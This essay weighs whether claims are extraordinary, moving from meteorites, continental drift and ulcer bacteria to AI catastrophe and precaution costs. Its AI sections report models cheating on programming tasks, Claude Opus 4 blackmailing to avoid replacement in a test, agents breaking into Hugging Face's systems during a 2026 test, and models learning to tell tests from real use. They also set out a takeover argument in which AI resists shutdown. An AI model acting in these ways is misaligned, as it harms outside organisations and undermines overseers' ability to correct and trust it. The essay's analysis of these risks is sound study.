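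In September 1768, harvesters at Lucé in France heard thunderclaps and saw a stone plunge into a field. The Royal Academy of Sciences asked three chemists, including Antoine Lavoisier, to examine it. They analysed the stone but misread the result, deciding that it was sandstone rich in pyrite, an iron mineral, and that lightning had struck it on the ground, although the sky had been clear. The popular story, in which Lavoisier declares that stones cannot fall from the sky because there are no stones in the sky, leaves out this analysis. When a similar stone arrived from Normandy, the chemists inferred that lightning tends to strike rocks containing pyrite. A third stone, from Artois, was almost identical, and the Academy published a note asking physicists for any new information on the subject.

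More witnesses did not satisfy scholars, who wanted something they could observe or test for themselves. In 1790 a fireball exploded over southern France, and a mayor certified that at least 300 people had seen stones fall around Barbotan. A journal editor lamented that a whole town would vouch for a folk tale. In 1796 the editors of another journal gave a better reason for doubt. They argued that a fireball dazzles everyone who sees it, so people run to look for what fell and decide that any blackish stone they find has just landed. If all 300 witnesses had made this mistake, their agreement would be weak evidence.

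The German physicist Ernst Chladni, who had trained as a lawyer, took the witnesses more seriously. In a 1794 book, he compared 18 reported falls from different countries and centuries and argued that the accounts were too alike to be inventions. He also proposed that the stones came from space and caused fireballs as they fell. German reviewers were scornful of the book. Chladni had done his research in a library and, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Didn’t Believe in Meteorites Until 1803*, had not visited the site of a fall or interviewed anyone who saw one.

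Better evidence soon arrived, partly by luck. Hundreds of stones fell near Siena in June 1794, and a 56-pound stone fell in Yorkshire the following year. The chemist Edward Howard and the mineralogist Jacques-Louis de Bournon compared stones from several falls, including one in India. In February 1802 they reported that the stones closely resembled one another but not any known rock from the Earth's crust. Howard also found nickel in the stones' metal grains and in lumps of iron that people said had fallen from the sky. This answered the editors' objection, because people in Italy, England and India who had merely picked up dark stones from the ground would have picked up different local rocks.

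Howard's results persuaded leading scientists in England, France and Germany, and the remaining sceptics conceded after nearly 3,000 stones fell at L'Aigle in Normandy in April 1803. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot went to investigate, and the American Astronomical Society (2018) says he sought out a variety of witnesses, considered their possible biases, and compared the stones with local rock.

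L'Aigle settled only that stones fall from the sky, although Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day* gives the popular account that it convinced nearly everyone they come from beyond the Earth's atmosphere. McCall, Bowden and Howarth explain in *The history of meteoritics* that scientists went on arguing that the stones formed in the atmosphere or came from volcanoes on the Moon. They gave up both theories after 1860, but measurements of orbits did not show that meteorites belong to the solar system until the 1950s.

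Leading scientists accepted that stones fall from the sky only 33 years after the Lucé analysis and eight years after Chladni's book. The delay did little practical harm, but some evidence was lost because of it. In 1755 Domenico Tata, later a professor in Naples, obtained a stone and a witness report from Calabria. His friends warned him that scholars would ridicule him, so he published nothing about it until 1794, and by then the stone had disappeared.

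### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. People had noticed centuries earlier that South America would fit against Africa. Wegener added that the two continents had matching rocks and fossils, including those of a small freshwater reptile that could hardly have swum the Atlantic. Most geologists preferred the explanation that animals had crossed on land bridges that later sank.

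Critics asked what force could move a continent. Wegener suggested the tides and the Earth's rotation, but the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that these were far too weak. Wegener also relied on poor measurements that put Greenland's drift away from Europe at more than ten metres a year, when the real figure is about two centimetres. The critics were right about much of his theory, but geologists now accept its main claim, that continents move. They think that continents and ocean floor move together as parts of the same plates, whereas Wegener pictured continents ploughing through the ocean floor.

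The historian Naomi Oreskes argues in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999) that the usual explanation, the lack of a known mechanism, does not fully explain why geologists rejected drift, since they had accepted ice ages without agreeing on their cause. By about 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes had also suggested a more promising mechanism, slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust. Oreskes thinks many American geologists disliked Wegener's method because he seemed to start from a theory and collect facts to fit it. Not every geologist rejected drift, and Alexander du Toit, in South Africa, defended it for years.

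Most geologists changed their minds in the 1960s because of magnetism in the sea floor. Molten rock rises at mid-ocean ridges and, as it cools, records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which reverses from time to time. In 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews reasoned that if the sea floor spreads outwards from a ridge, it should carry matching magnetic stripes on either side. Ship surveys published in 1966 showed an almost perfectly symmetrical pattern in the Pacific, which would be very hard to explain if the sea floor had stayed still.

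By about 1967, some 55 years after Wegener's proposal, continental drift was part of mainstream geology. Gradowski blames ridicule for much of the delay. She quotes Vine, who wrote that no self-respecting geologist in the Northern Hemisphere seemed willing to risk his reputation on a full-length article about drift. Ridicule also affected how people treated new data. When the American mapmaker Marie Tharp found signs of a rift along the middle of the Atlantic in the early 1950s, her colleague Bruce Heezen at first dismissed her finding as "girl talk" because it looked too much like drift.

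Besides ridicule, a lack of evidence delayed acceptance. Ships did not tow magnetometers across the oceans until after the Second World War, and the US Navy paid for much of the surveying because it was interested in submarines. Even sympathetic geologists could not have collected this evidence in 1920. Gradowski cites geologists who thought the delay had held back their understanding of earthquakes and volcanoes and their search for minerals, though nobody has reliably measured the loss.

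### Bacteria and ulcers

For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed ulcers of the stomach and duodenum (the first part of the intestine) mainly on acid. They had good evidence that acid mattered, because drugs that reduced it healed ulcers, although the ulcers usually came back. Most doctors also thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live there. In 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer seemed to confirm this when he found no spiral bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients. But he had used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly, so he could easily have missed them.

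In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, began noticing spiral bacteria in inflamed stomachs. He and a younger doctor, Barry Marshall, studied 100 patients and found the bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in almost everyone who had an ulcer. The Lancet published their first letters in 1983 and their full study in 1984.

Critics reasonably asked whether the bacteria caused ulcers or just settled in stomachs that were already damaged. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria. His stomach became inflamed, but he did not develop an ulcer, so the experiment did not prove that the bacteria cause ulcers, as people often say it did. Clinical trials provided better evidence. In 1988 Marshall, Warren and their colleagues reported that duodenal ulcers returned within a year in 84 per cent of patients who still had the bacteria and in 21 per cent of those who no longer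 had them. In an Austrian trial published in 1993, ulcers returned in 86 per cent of patients who took an acid-reducing drug with a placebo and in 8 per cent of those who took the same drug with antibiotics.

Researchers could run these trials without knowing exactly how the bacteria caused ulcers. Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy* argues more generally that a medical claim can be plausible before anyone knows the mechanism.

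In 1994, eleven years after the first letters, a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carried the bacteria. In popular accounts, Marshall was an outcast during those years, and other doctors refused to listen to him. The American doctor Kimball Atwood disputed this in the Skeptical Inquirer in 2004. A leading journal had published the work promptly, and researchers in other countries soon began to study the bacteria. The delay still hurt patients, since some had bleeding, operations or years of medication that a course of antibiotics might have prevented. It is hard to say how many, because doctors would have needed several years to test the treatment even if they had all welcomed the idea.

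### What a list of vindicated ideas can show

Gradowski quotes Carl Sagan's retort to people who compare themselves with ridiculed geniuses: "they also laughed at Bozo the Clown". Historians write about Wegener because he was right that continents move, but few people write about the thousands whose ideas were just as unpopular and turned out to be wrong.

Suppose that scientists have dismissed 10,000 claims and that ten of these later proved true. The scientists would have been right 99.9 per cent of the time. But writers would keep retelling the ten exceptions, and a reader who knew only those stories might conclude that scientists are hopeless at judging new ideas. The reader couldn't tell from the stories alone whether the scientists' record was this good or much worse.

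| Claims dismissed | Later proved true | Dismissals that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 50 per cent |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99 per cent |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.9 per cent |

To choose between these rows, we would need to know how many claims scientists have dismissed. Nobody has counted them, and it would be hard to decide what to count. The number of mistakes could also be higher than ten, because a list of vindicated ideas leaves out any true ideas that scientists still reject. The famous cases therefore prove that scientists sometimes dismiss true ideas, but not that they do so often.

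If only 10 of 10,000 claims are true, a rule that rejects them all is right 99.9 per cent of the time but can still miss valuable discoveries. If a reliable test of each claim cost $100,000, testing them all would cost $1 billion, or $100 million for each true idea. That would be worth paying for a cure for ulcers, but not for most of the other discoveries people propose. Scientists can therefore have good reason to test some claims in a large group even when they are right to disbelieve nearly all of them.

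Anyone who compares their idea with continental drift should explain what the two share that false ideas lack. Gradowski notes that nearly all the successful fringe theories she has studied came from outsiders to the field. But inventors of perpetual-motion machines are usually outsiders too. Being an outsider would count in favour of an idea only if it were more common among people who turn out to be right than among those who turn out to be wrong.

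### How the successful ideas succeeded

Scientists accepted falling stones, drifting continents and ulcer bacteria without lowering their standards. The nickel Howard found in the stones, the magnetic stripes on the seafloor and the results of the antibiotic trials overcame serious doubts because they would have been very improbable if the ideas were false. So a demand for strong evidence does not always defeat a true idea, and in these cases it helped to separate what was right from what was wrong. Chladni, for example, was right that stones fall from space but wrong to think that fireballs were as large as they looked.

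But this is partly true by definition, because we call an idea vindicated only after someone has produced the evidence. Other true ideas may have failed because their supporters lacked money, instruments or access to a journal. Wegener could not have surveyed the Pacific, and Chladni needed other people to analyse the stones.

The Greek doctor John Lykoudis began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958 and reported many successes, but he ran no controlled trial. Ulcers often heal for a while without treatment, so other doctors had reason to doubt that his remedy worked, but less reason to leave it untested. The Greek authorities fined him in 1968, and he died before Marshall and Warren published their work on bacteria and ulcers.

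### Polanyi's defence of orthodoxy

The chemist Michael Polanyi defended scientific orthodoxy, though he had good reason to resent it. In 1914 he proposed a theory of adsorption, the process by which gas molecules stick to a solid surface. He thought the solid's attraction reached far enough to hold several layers of molecules. Most chemists preferred Irving Langmuir's theory that the surface held only one layer. When Polanyi presented his ideas in Berlin, Albert Einstein and the chemist Fritz Haber thought he had ignored what physicists knew about the structure of matter. By 1930 physicists had identified a force between molecules that could explain the attraction, but chemists neglected his theory for roughly two more decades.

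Polanyi told this story in *The Potential Theory of Adsorption* (1963). He believed his theory had been right all along, but he did not ask science to become more permissive. He argued that scientists constantly meet results that seem to contradict what they know, and that most of these are mistakes. Scientists who stopped to explain every one would have no time for anything else, so they must presume that such results are wrong, and they will sometimes reject a true one. A year earlier, in *The Republic of Science* (1962), Polanyi had compared the scientific community to an economy, in which independent people cooperate freely.

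Polanyi's defence of the system carries some weight because he had suffered from it. But he had other successful research to build a career on, and the same treatment might end the career of a young scientist whose only idea was unpopular. Polanyi accepted that dissent was risky for the dissenter. His argument gives referees a good reason to presume that a strange result is wrong, but it is a much weaker reason to fire the scientist who reports it.

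### Belief, funding and punishment

People who say a claim has not met the burden of proof may want to withhold belief, deny the researcher money, or punish him for the research. An unmet burden of proof justifies withholding belief. A scholar in 1790 could reasonably say he was not yet convinced that stones fell at Barbotan. Under Truzzi's distinction between doubt and denial, he needed more support to call such a fall physically impossible.

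Whether to fund a test also depends on its cost and the value of a possible discovery. In 1984 a doctor could doubt that bacteria caused ulcers and still want to pay for a trial, because ulcers were common and antibiotics already existed.

A claim's failure to meet the burden of proof is no reason to punish people for investigating it, because they can meet that burden only by looking for evidence. Institutions may still penalise fraud, and regulators may stop doctors from selling untested remedies. They do so to protect people from harm, and the same rules should apply when the idea is popular.

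Ridicule can also distort the evidence that critics rely on. William Bingley had pieces of a stone that fell in Ireland in 1779, and people mocked him when he described the fall. He didn't send his account to a magazine until 1796, after others had published reports of similar falls. A scholar searching the journals in the 1780s would have found few reports of falling stones, partly because witnesses like Bingley expected ridicule.

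## Whether AI catastrophe is an extraordinary claim

People who doubt warnings about AI often answer them much as the hiker's friend answers the hiker. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary.
2. Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.
3. Nobody has produced such evidence.
4. People may therefore set the claim aside.

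If "extraordinary" means very improbable given what people already know, the second premise follows from Bayes' rule. The other two premises are harder to judge, partly because people who use this argument have different claims in mind.

### Who makes the argument

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave a blunt version in a June 2023 essay for his investment firm, a16z. He wrote that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He called the warnings "non-scientific" and asked what would falsify them. He complained that the only answer was usually "You can't prove it won't happen!" Anyone who gives only that answer is arguing from ignorance, as Senator McCarthy did. Andreessen also compared people who worry about AI to an apocalyptic cult, but a justified worry can attract a cult too.

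*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI models to reconstruct the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. In that reconstruction, Marc Andreessen treats the destruction of humanity by AI as an extraordinary claim. In a 2026 interview with Michael Malice, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity*, he still traces many common fears about technology to a misunderstanding of innovation.

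The philosopher David Thorstad is more careful. His blog post *Epistemics* (2023) discusses claims common among effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. One is that humanity faces a very high risk of extinction or permanent collapse. Thorstad says people who believe this owe everyone else "many excellent reasons", and he asks to see them. But his detailed examples are about UFOs and Japanese monetary policy, so the post does not examine the evidence about AI. He also introduces the claims as ones that most observers find extraordinary, and majority opinion is a poor test of whether a claim is extraordinary.

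Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* uses a better definition, which is that a claim is extraordinary if it has a low prior probability. The paper applies this to a narrower idea than AI catastrophe, that AI will improve itself faster and faster until it is as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above mice.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Barnett and his colleagues have an interest in the answer because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They want a theory that makes testable predictions about today's weaker systems, and they call the book's thesis "functionally unfalsifiable" without one. They do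 not demand proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists.

Andreessen denies that AI could turn on people at all, Thorstad doubts that its intelligence will grow explosively, and Barnett and colleagues reject the claim that extinction is nearly certain. A reader could agree with Thorstad, or with Barnett and colleagues, and still worry about AI.

### Four different claims

People who say that AI is dangerous may mean any of the following.

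- AI systems sometimes act against their instructions.
- AI could cause mass casualties.
- More capable AI systems could escape human control for good.
- Permanent loss of control is nearly certain if people build such systems.

Believing that a permanent loss of control could happen is very different from being nearly certain that it will. A probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9, while 95 per cent is odds of 19 to 1, which are 171 times as high. From the same prior, reaching 95 per cent therefore takes evidence with a likelihood ratio 171 times as large as reaching 10 per cent does. The word "could" covers both views, so anyone who says that AI could destroy humanity should also say roughly how likely they think it is.

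### AI systems that act against instructions

The claim that AI systems sometimes disobey was never extraordinary, since software often does things its makers did not intend. Yudkowsky and Soares list several examples, which Barnett and colleagues repeat. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks. In a fictional scenario Anthropic devised as a test, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced.

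More serious cases followed in 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, partly because of human error in configuring the tests.

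These incidents leave little doubt that AI systems can do harmful things nobody asked them to do, which makes Andreessen's comparison with a toaster hard to defend. He may still be right that AI systems do not want anything in the way people do, but Hugging Face would have been harmed either way.

### AI and mass casualties

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) separates two ways AI might lead to extinction. People might misuse it or have an accident with it, for example by developing biological or chemical weapons, or AI systems might pursue goals that conflict with human interests. Misuse does not require AI smarter than people, so Thorstad's doubts about an intelligence explosion do not apply to it.

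Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which a system for designing medicines proposed thousands of potentially poisonous molecules instead. Somebody would still have to make one of these molecules and use it as a weapon. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and plenty of money, yet its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed fewer than twenty people. AI might have helped the cult with some of its technical problems, but not all.

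Developers publish their own assessments of this danger. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for helping people create novel chemical or biological weapons. A company rating its own product has a reason to be lenient, and a model below the threshold can still be dangerous.

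Given the history of terrorism and war, it would not be extraordinary if somebody eventually used AI to kill many people. Human extinction this way is much less likely, since an attack would have to reach people on remote islands and in every other isolated place.

### Losing control for good

Most of the argument about AI and extinction concerns systems that pursue their own goals. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning roughly as follows.

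1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want an AI system to do.
2. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and gains more resources, so a capable system will probably seek these things.
3. AI systems that can improve themselves may quickly become far more intelligent than people.
4. When people notice that a system is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it or shut it down, it will probably resist.
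5. People could not overpower a system that was far more intelligent than they are.

The first step resembles the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Claude Opus 4's blackmail supports the second and fourth steps only weakly, because Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options.

Thorstad disputes the third step. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows that much in under 18 months and then approaches infinity. Thorstad answers that good ideas usually become harder to find. Computer chips kept improving at the usual rate between 1971 and 2014 only because companies spent vastly more on research. By the end of that period, each unit of research achieved about an eighteenth as much as it had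 at the start. Thorstad also points out that fast growth often slows down. A famous twentieth-century model projected that the human population would become infinite in 2026, but population growth has since slowed.

These are good reasons to give an intelligence explosion a low prior probability. A defender can reply that some kinds of acceleration last a long time, since the world economy has grown faster and faster over thousands of years. The argument for AI catastrophe may also work without an explosion, and Thorstad's criticism does not refute that version. If companies ran millions of copies of a system only slightly better than people at most jobs, and came to depend on them, people might find it very hard to take back control.

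Yudkowsky and Soares say developers have only one chance to control a very powerful AI, because nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. Barnett and colleagues reply that people will get plenty of practice before AI becomes too powerful, because there are many stages between a powerless system and one that could take over the world. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not wipe out humanity. They add that OpenAI's models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

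This is a strong argument against the idea that developers get only one chance, but practice helps only if people notice the failures and if powerful systems fail in the same ways as weak ones. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently but were improving in relevant areas. It also said that models had become better at telling tests from real use. A model that can do this might behave well only during tests.

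### What the experts think

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers on this question, conducted in 2023 with 2,778 respondents. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5 per cent. Other respondents were asked for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one, so the answers were rough impressions that depended on the wording.

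Many researchers may not know the arguments well. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Of these, 78 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for the second step of the argument above. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Studying the arguments might make experts more worried, or experts who were already worried might be more likely to study them.

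Some prominent people give higher figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. It also reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes extinction, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". These figures concern different outcomes over different periods, so averaging them would be misleading. The people who gave them have also influenced one another, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than if each had reached his view alone.

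In 2025 Anthropic assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on goals of its own, and rated it very low but not negligible. This is consistent with Hubinger's forecast, because Anthropic was assessing one existing model, while he was forecasting the effect of all the models that people might build in ten years.

Other experts think the danger is very small. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who called the idea that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She doubts that a superintelligent system would disregard human values. That is also a forecast, and she would have to explain why intelligence would make a system care about those values.

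The academic literature does not settle the question. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found many bold claims with little support, and almost no discussion of practical conditions such as the supply of chips and money. Thorstad's paper was one of the few they praised for looking at practical limits. They also think precise probabilities make guesses look more scientific than they are. This is a fair warning, though a vague word like "unlikely" can hide a guess just as well.

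### Near-certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares go much further than the median researcher. They argue that training an AI system is like evolution by natural selection. Nobody could have predicted that evolution, which selects for survival and reproduction, would produce a species that loves ice cream. Likewise, they say, developers cannot predict what a powerful AI system will want, and such a system is "vanishingly unlikely" to want what people want.

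Barnett and colleagues think evolution is a poor comparison for AI training. Evolution can shape behaviour only through genes, which hold very little of the information in a brain. Developers adjust every connection in an AI system directly, which is more like how a person learns. Someone raised in a culture that condemns lending money at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too.

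This makes near-certainty hard to defend, but it does not show that training is reliable. Some people reject the values they grew up with, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet learned to cheat. If training usually gives developers roughly what they want, the risk depends on how often it fails badly and whether they would notice. Neither comparison provides enough evidence to raise someone's estimate from 10 per cent to 95.

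The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. In Koçak and colleagues' reconstruction, he compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual-motion machine, because developers would have to keep extremely complex software free of serious faults for a hundred years or more. Probably nobody can guarantee this, but engineers cannot guarantee that a bridge will never fall down either, and most bridges stay up. Yampolskiy must also assume that the yearly risk stays high. If the chance of losing control were 1 per cent every year, the risk over a century would be 63 per cent. If people learned from experience and halved the yearly risk every ten years, it would be less than 20 per cent.

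### How much the incidents favour catastrophe

People who expect a catastrophe say that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face are what they predicted. People who expect only manageable trouble can say the same, since new technologies often cause accidents before engineers make them safe. The incidents are therefore much better evidence that AI will cause trouble than that it will cause a catastrophe.

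Suppose a reader at the start of 2026 gave each view of the future the probability in the second column of this table. The third column gives the chance that agents would have broken into outside systems by now if that view is right. All these figures are illustrative.

| How AI turns out | Probability before the incidents | Chance of such incidents | Probability after the incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
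| No serious trouble | 50 per cent | 10 per cent | 14 per cent |
| Manageable trouble | 45 per cent | 60 per cent | 74 per cent |
| Catastrophe | 5 per cent | 90 per cent | 12 per cent |

The probability of catastrophe more than doubles, mainly because the incidents are strong evidence against a future without serious trouble. Someone who had already ruled out that future would have started at 10 per cent and should now be at only about 14.

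Future evidence could better distinguish manageable trouble from catastrophe. If people can manage the trouble, their repairs should last, and break-ins should become rarer even as agents become more capable. If people are losing control, each new generation of agents should get past the latest barriers, and developers should take longer to find out. OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' work, which is a bad sign, although the company did contain them. METR's finding is somewhat reassuring, since agents that try to discover how a test works are less alarming than agents that try to gain lasting power.

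The incidents may also fail to end the debate because the two sides disagree less about current facts than about causes and forecasts. Koçak and colleagues compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, from podcasts recorded before the incidents. About two-thirds of the basic disagreements were over causes and forecasts, and 19 per cent were over current facts. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and AI models sorted the disagreements. But the pattern makes sense, because two people can agree about what happened at Hugging Face and still disagree about whether people can prevent something worse.

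### Whether the claim is unfalsifiable

Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss AI's good behaviour as an act. They compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. They say this suspicion is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

People trust the colleague because they know a lot about humans, who rarely poison their coworkers. People know much less about AI systems, which companies train to seem helpful. A system would therefore probably be friendly today whether or not it would be dangerous with more power, so its friendliness is weak evidence of safety.

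Weak evidence can still accumulate. Suppose a dangerous system behaves badly in 2 per cent of tests and a safe one in 1 per cent. A single bad result doubles the odds that the system is dangerous, while a single good result lowers them by only about 1 per cent. But a hundred independent good results in a row lower the odds by almost two-thirds. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore cannot count the bad results and ignore the good ones.

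Barnett and colleagues sometimes make the opposite mistake. They say that blackmail and cheating are human behaviour, so AI systems that do these things are evidence against the theory that AI has alien motives. That may be true, but a system does not need alien motives to be dangerous. A blackmailer with ordinary human motives would be a disaster if he had more power than any government.

Nobody can falsify a forecast about superintelligence before someone builds one, but the reasoning behind the forecast has testable implications for existing systems. For example, if capable systems tend to protect themselves, more capable models should resist shutdown more often, at least when they have an opportunity and their developers have not trained the tendency away. If testers found the opposite in model after model, in situations the models could not tell from real ones, people who rely on that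 reasoning should become less confident. Their best answer to Andreessen would be to say in advance how much less confident they would become.

### Whether safety is the extraordinary claim

Some people turn the maxim around and argue that the belief in safe AI is the extreme one. *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that optimists rightly find a particular story, such as the plot of *The Terminator*, improbable, but forget the many other ways for things to go wrong. The post argues that disaster follows from five premises: AI keeps improving, intelligence always helps, nobody knows how to give AI human values, resources are finite, and nobody can stop an AI that is more intelligent than people.

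*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a more modest argument by Alex Flint. He holds that highly capable AI is likely this century, that rapid shifts in power have been dangerous in the past, and that companies competing for profit increase the danger. His last premise, that prudence demands precaution, is about what to do rather than what to believe.

A warning does not need a detailed story. If there were ten unrelated routes to disaster, each with a 1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be almost 10 per cent. But an argument that depends on several premises becomes weaker with each one that might be false. If each of the LessWrong writer's five premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent. People on both sides can reach the number they like by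 listing only routes or only premises, so it helps to list both.

The five premises are also less obvious than the writer thinks. One reader of the post pointed out that AI can keep improving without soon overtaking people. Another noted that companies can sell only systems that do roughly what customers want, so developers must already know something about controlling them. A conclusion is not an ordinary claim just because its believers think it follows naturally from what they know, since everyone thinks that about their own conclusions.

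The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes a better case that both sides should carry the same burden of proof. He considers two hypotheses, that people can build superintelligence by 2100 and that they cannot. Some sceptics treat "they cannot" like the claim that all swans are white, and assume that it holds until somebody produces a counterexample, in this case a superintelligence. Häggström replies that an enthusiast could just as well assume that superintelligence is coming until somebody finds an insurmountable obstacle. He argues for equal burdens because neither hypothesis is obviously more probable at the outset.

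This is a good reply to anyone who treats "it will not happen" as the default. But it concerns only whether people can build superintelligence. For a catastrophe to happen, people would also have to choose to build it, fail to make it safe and fail to stop it. A person could therefore give superintelligence an even chance and still think extinction is unlikely.

But someone who is very confident that AI is safe does need an argument. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years, and that very dense stars would not have survived if such black holes were dangerous. Nobody has an equally strong argument about AI, because there is no comparable natural record to check. Under Truzzi's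 distinction between doubt and denial, a reader who is not convinced that the risk is 10 per cent doesn't have to prove anything, but a reader who says it is below one in a million is making a strong claim that needs its own support.

### Comparison with Bigfoot and cold fusion

The sceptic's argument is at its best against Bigfoot, so it is worth checking how far AI resembles that case.

| | Bigfoot | Cold fusion | Permanent loss of control over AI |
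|---|---|---|---|
| What people claim | An animal exists now | A process happens now | An event may happen in the future |
| What a search could have found | A body, bones or DNA | Excess heat or nuclear products | Warning signs in weaker systems |
| What searches have found | Known animals and probable hoaxes | No effect that others can repeat on demand | Some warning signs |
| Expert opinion | Nearly unanimous against | Mostly against | Divided |
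| A decisive test before any harm | One specimen | One repeatable experiment | None, only partial tests |

A forecast cannot have direct evidence of the event it predicts, which is the kind of evidence the hiker lacks. If Bigfoot exists, people should have found its bones by now, but nobody in 2026 could have observed AI escaping human control in 2040. The absence of a catastrophe so far is therefore weak evidence against a later one, especially if past systems were too limited to cause it. Forecasts can still have excellent evidence. Astronomers predict eclipses using a precise theory that has worked many times, but nobody has such a theory for the behaviour of superintelligence.

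Searches for evidence have also had different results. Decades of looking for Bigfoot have found bears but no Bigfoot, whereas people who tested AI systems for deception and disobedience found both behaviors. If the hiker had caught a small, unfamiliar ape, his friend could still doubt that it would grow into a giant, but she could no longer tell him that he had no evidence.

Cold fusion is a closer comparison in one respect. Physicists doubted it because they understood atomic nuclei well and because the claim required several surprising things to happen at once. Thorstad doubts explosive growth for similar reasons, though economists understand research productivity much less precisely than physicists understand nuclei. The idea that people might lose control of machines more capable than themselves does not conflict with any theory as successful as nuclear physics.

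The clearest difference between these cases is expert opinion. If half of all zoologists thought there was at least a 5 per cent chance that Bigfoot existed, nobody would call the idea fringe. By that standard, the claim that there is a serious chance of losing control of AI isn't fringe either, even if it turns out to be false. AI researchers' opinions deserve less weight than zoologists' opinions about apes, because AI researchers know how today's systems work but have no record of forecasting what societies will do with much better ones. Still, anyone who calls the danger extraordinary has to explain why so many of the people who build AI systems are wrong about it. Far fewer researchers think catastrophe is nearly certain, and that claim does require extraordinary evidence.

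Finally, nobody could safely settle the argument about AI by building a superintelligence to see what it does. Researchers can test weaker systems, and those tests will be more informative if the systems resemble the ones people fear and cannot detect that they are being tested. As AI becomes more capable, it will resemble the feared systems more closely, but it may also get better at recognising tests.

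## Who must prove what when AI policy is decided

Governments have to decide what AI companies may build before anyone can settle how dangerous the most capable systems will be. They can have good reason to act against a danger they think will probably never arrive. A hiker who expects bears to leave his camp alone may still hang his food from a tree, because losing the food would be much worse than spending ten minutes hanging it.

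### When a precaution is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability of a harm, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of the risk that a precaution would remove, and *C* the cost of the precaution. The precaution is worth its cost when

*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*.

Suppose an AI company thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that criminals will steal its new model and do $50 billion of damage with it. The expected loss is $500 million. The company considers three precautions.

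| Precaution | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger computer security | $100 million | half | $250 million |
| Releasing the model a year later | $1 billion | half | $250 million |
| Security training for staff | $100 million | one-tenth | $50 million |

Only the stronger security is justified. The managers have good reason to pay for it even if they are 99 per cent sure that no such theft will happen. The delay costs too much to be worthwhile unless the chance of theft is above 4 per cent, and the training does too little to be worthwhile unless that chance is above 2 per cent.

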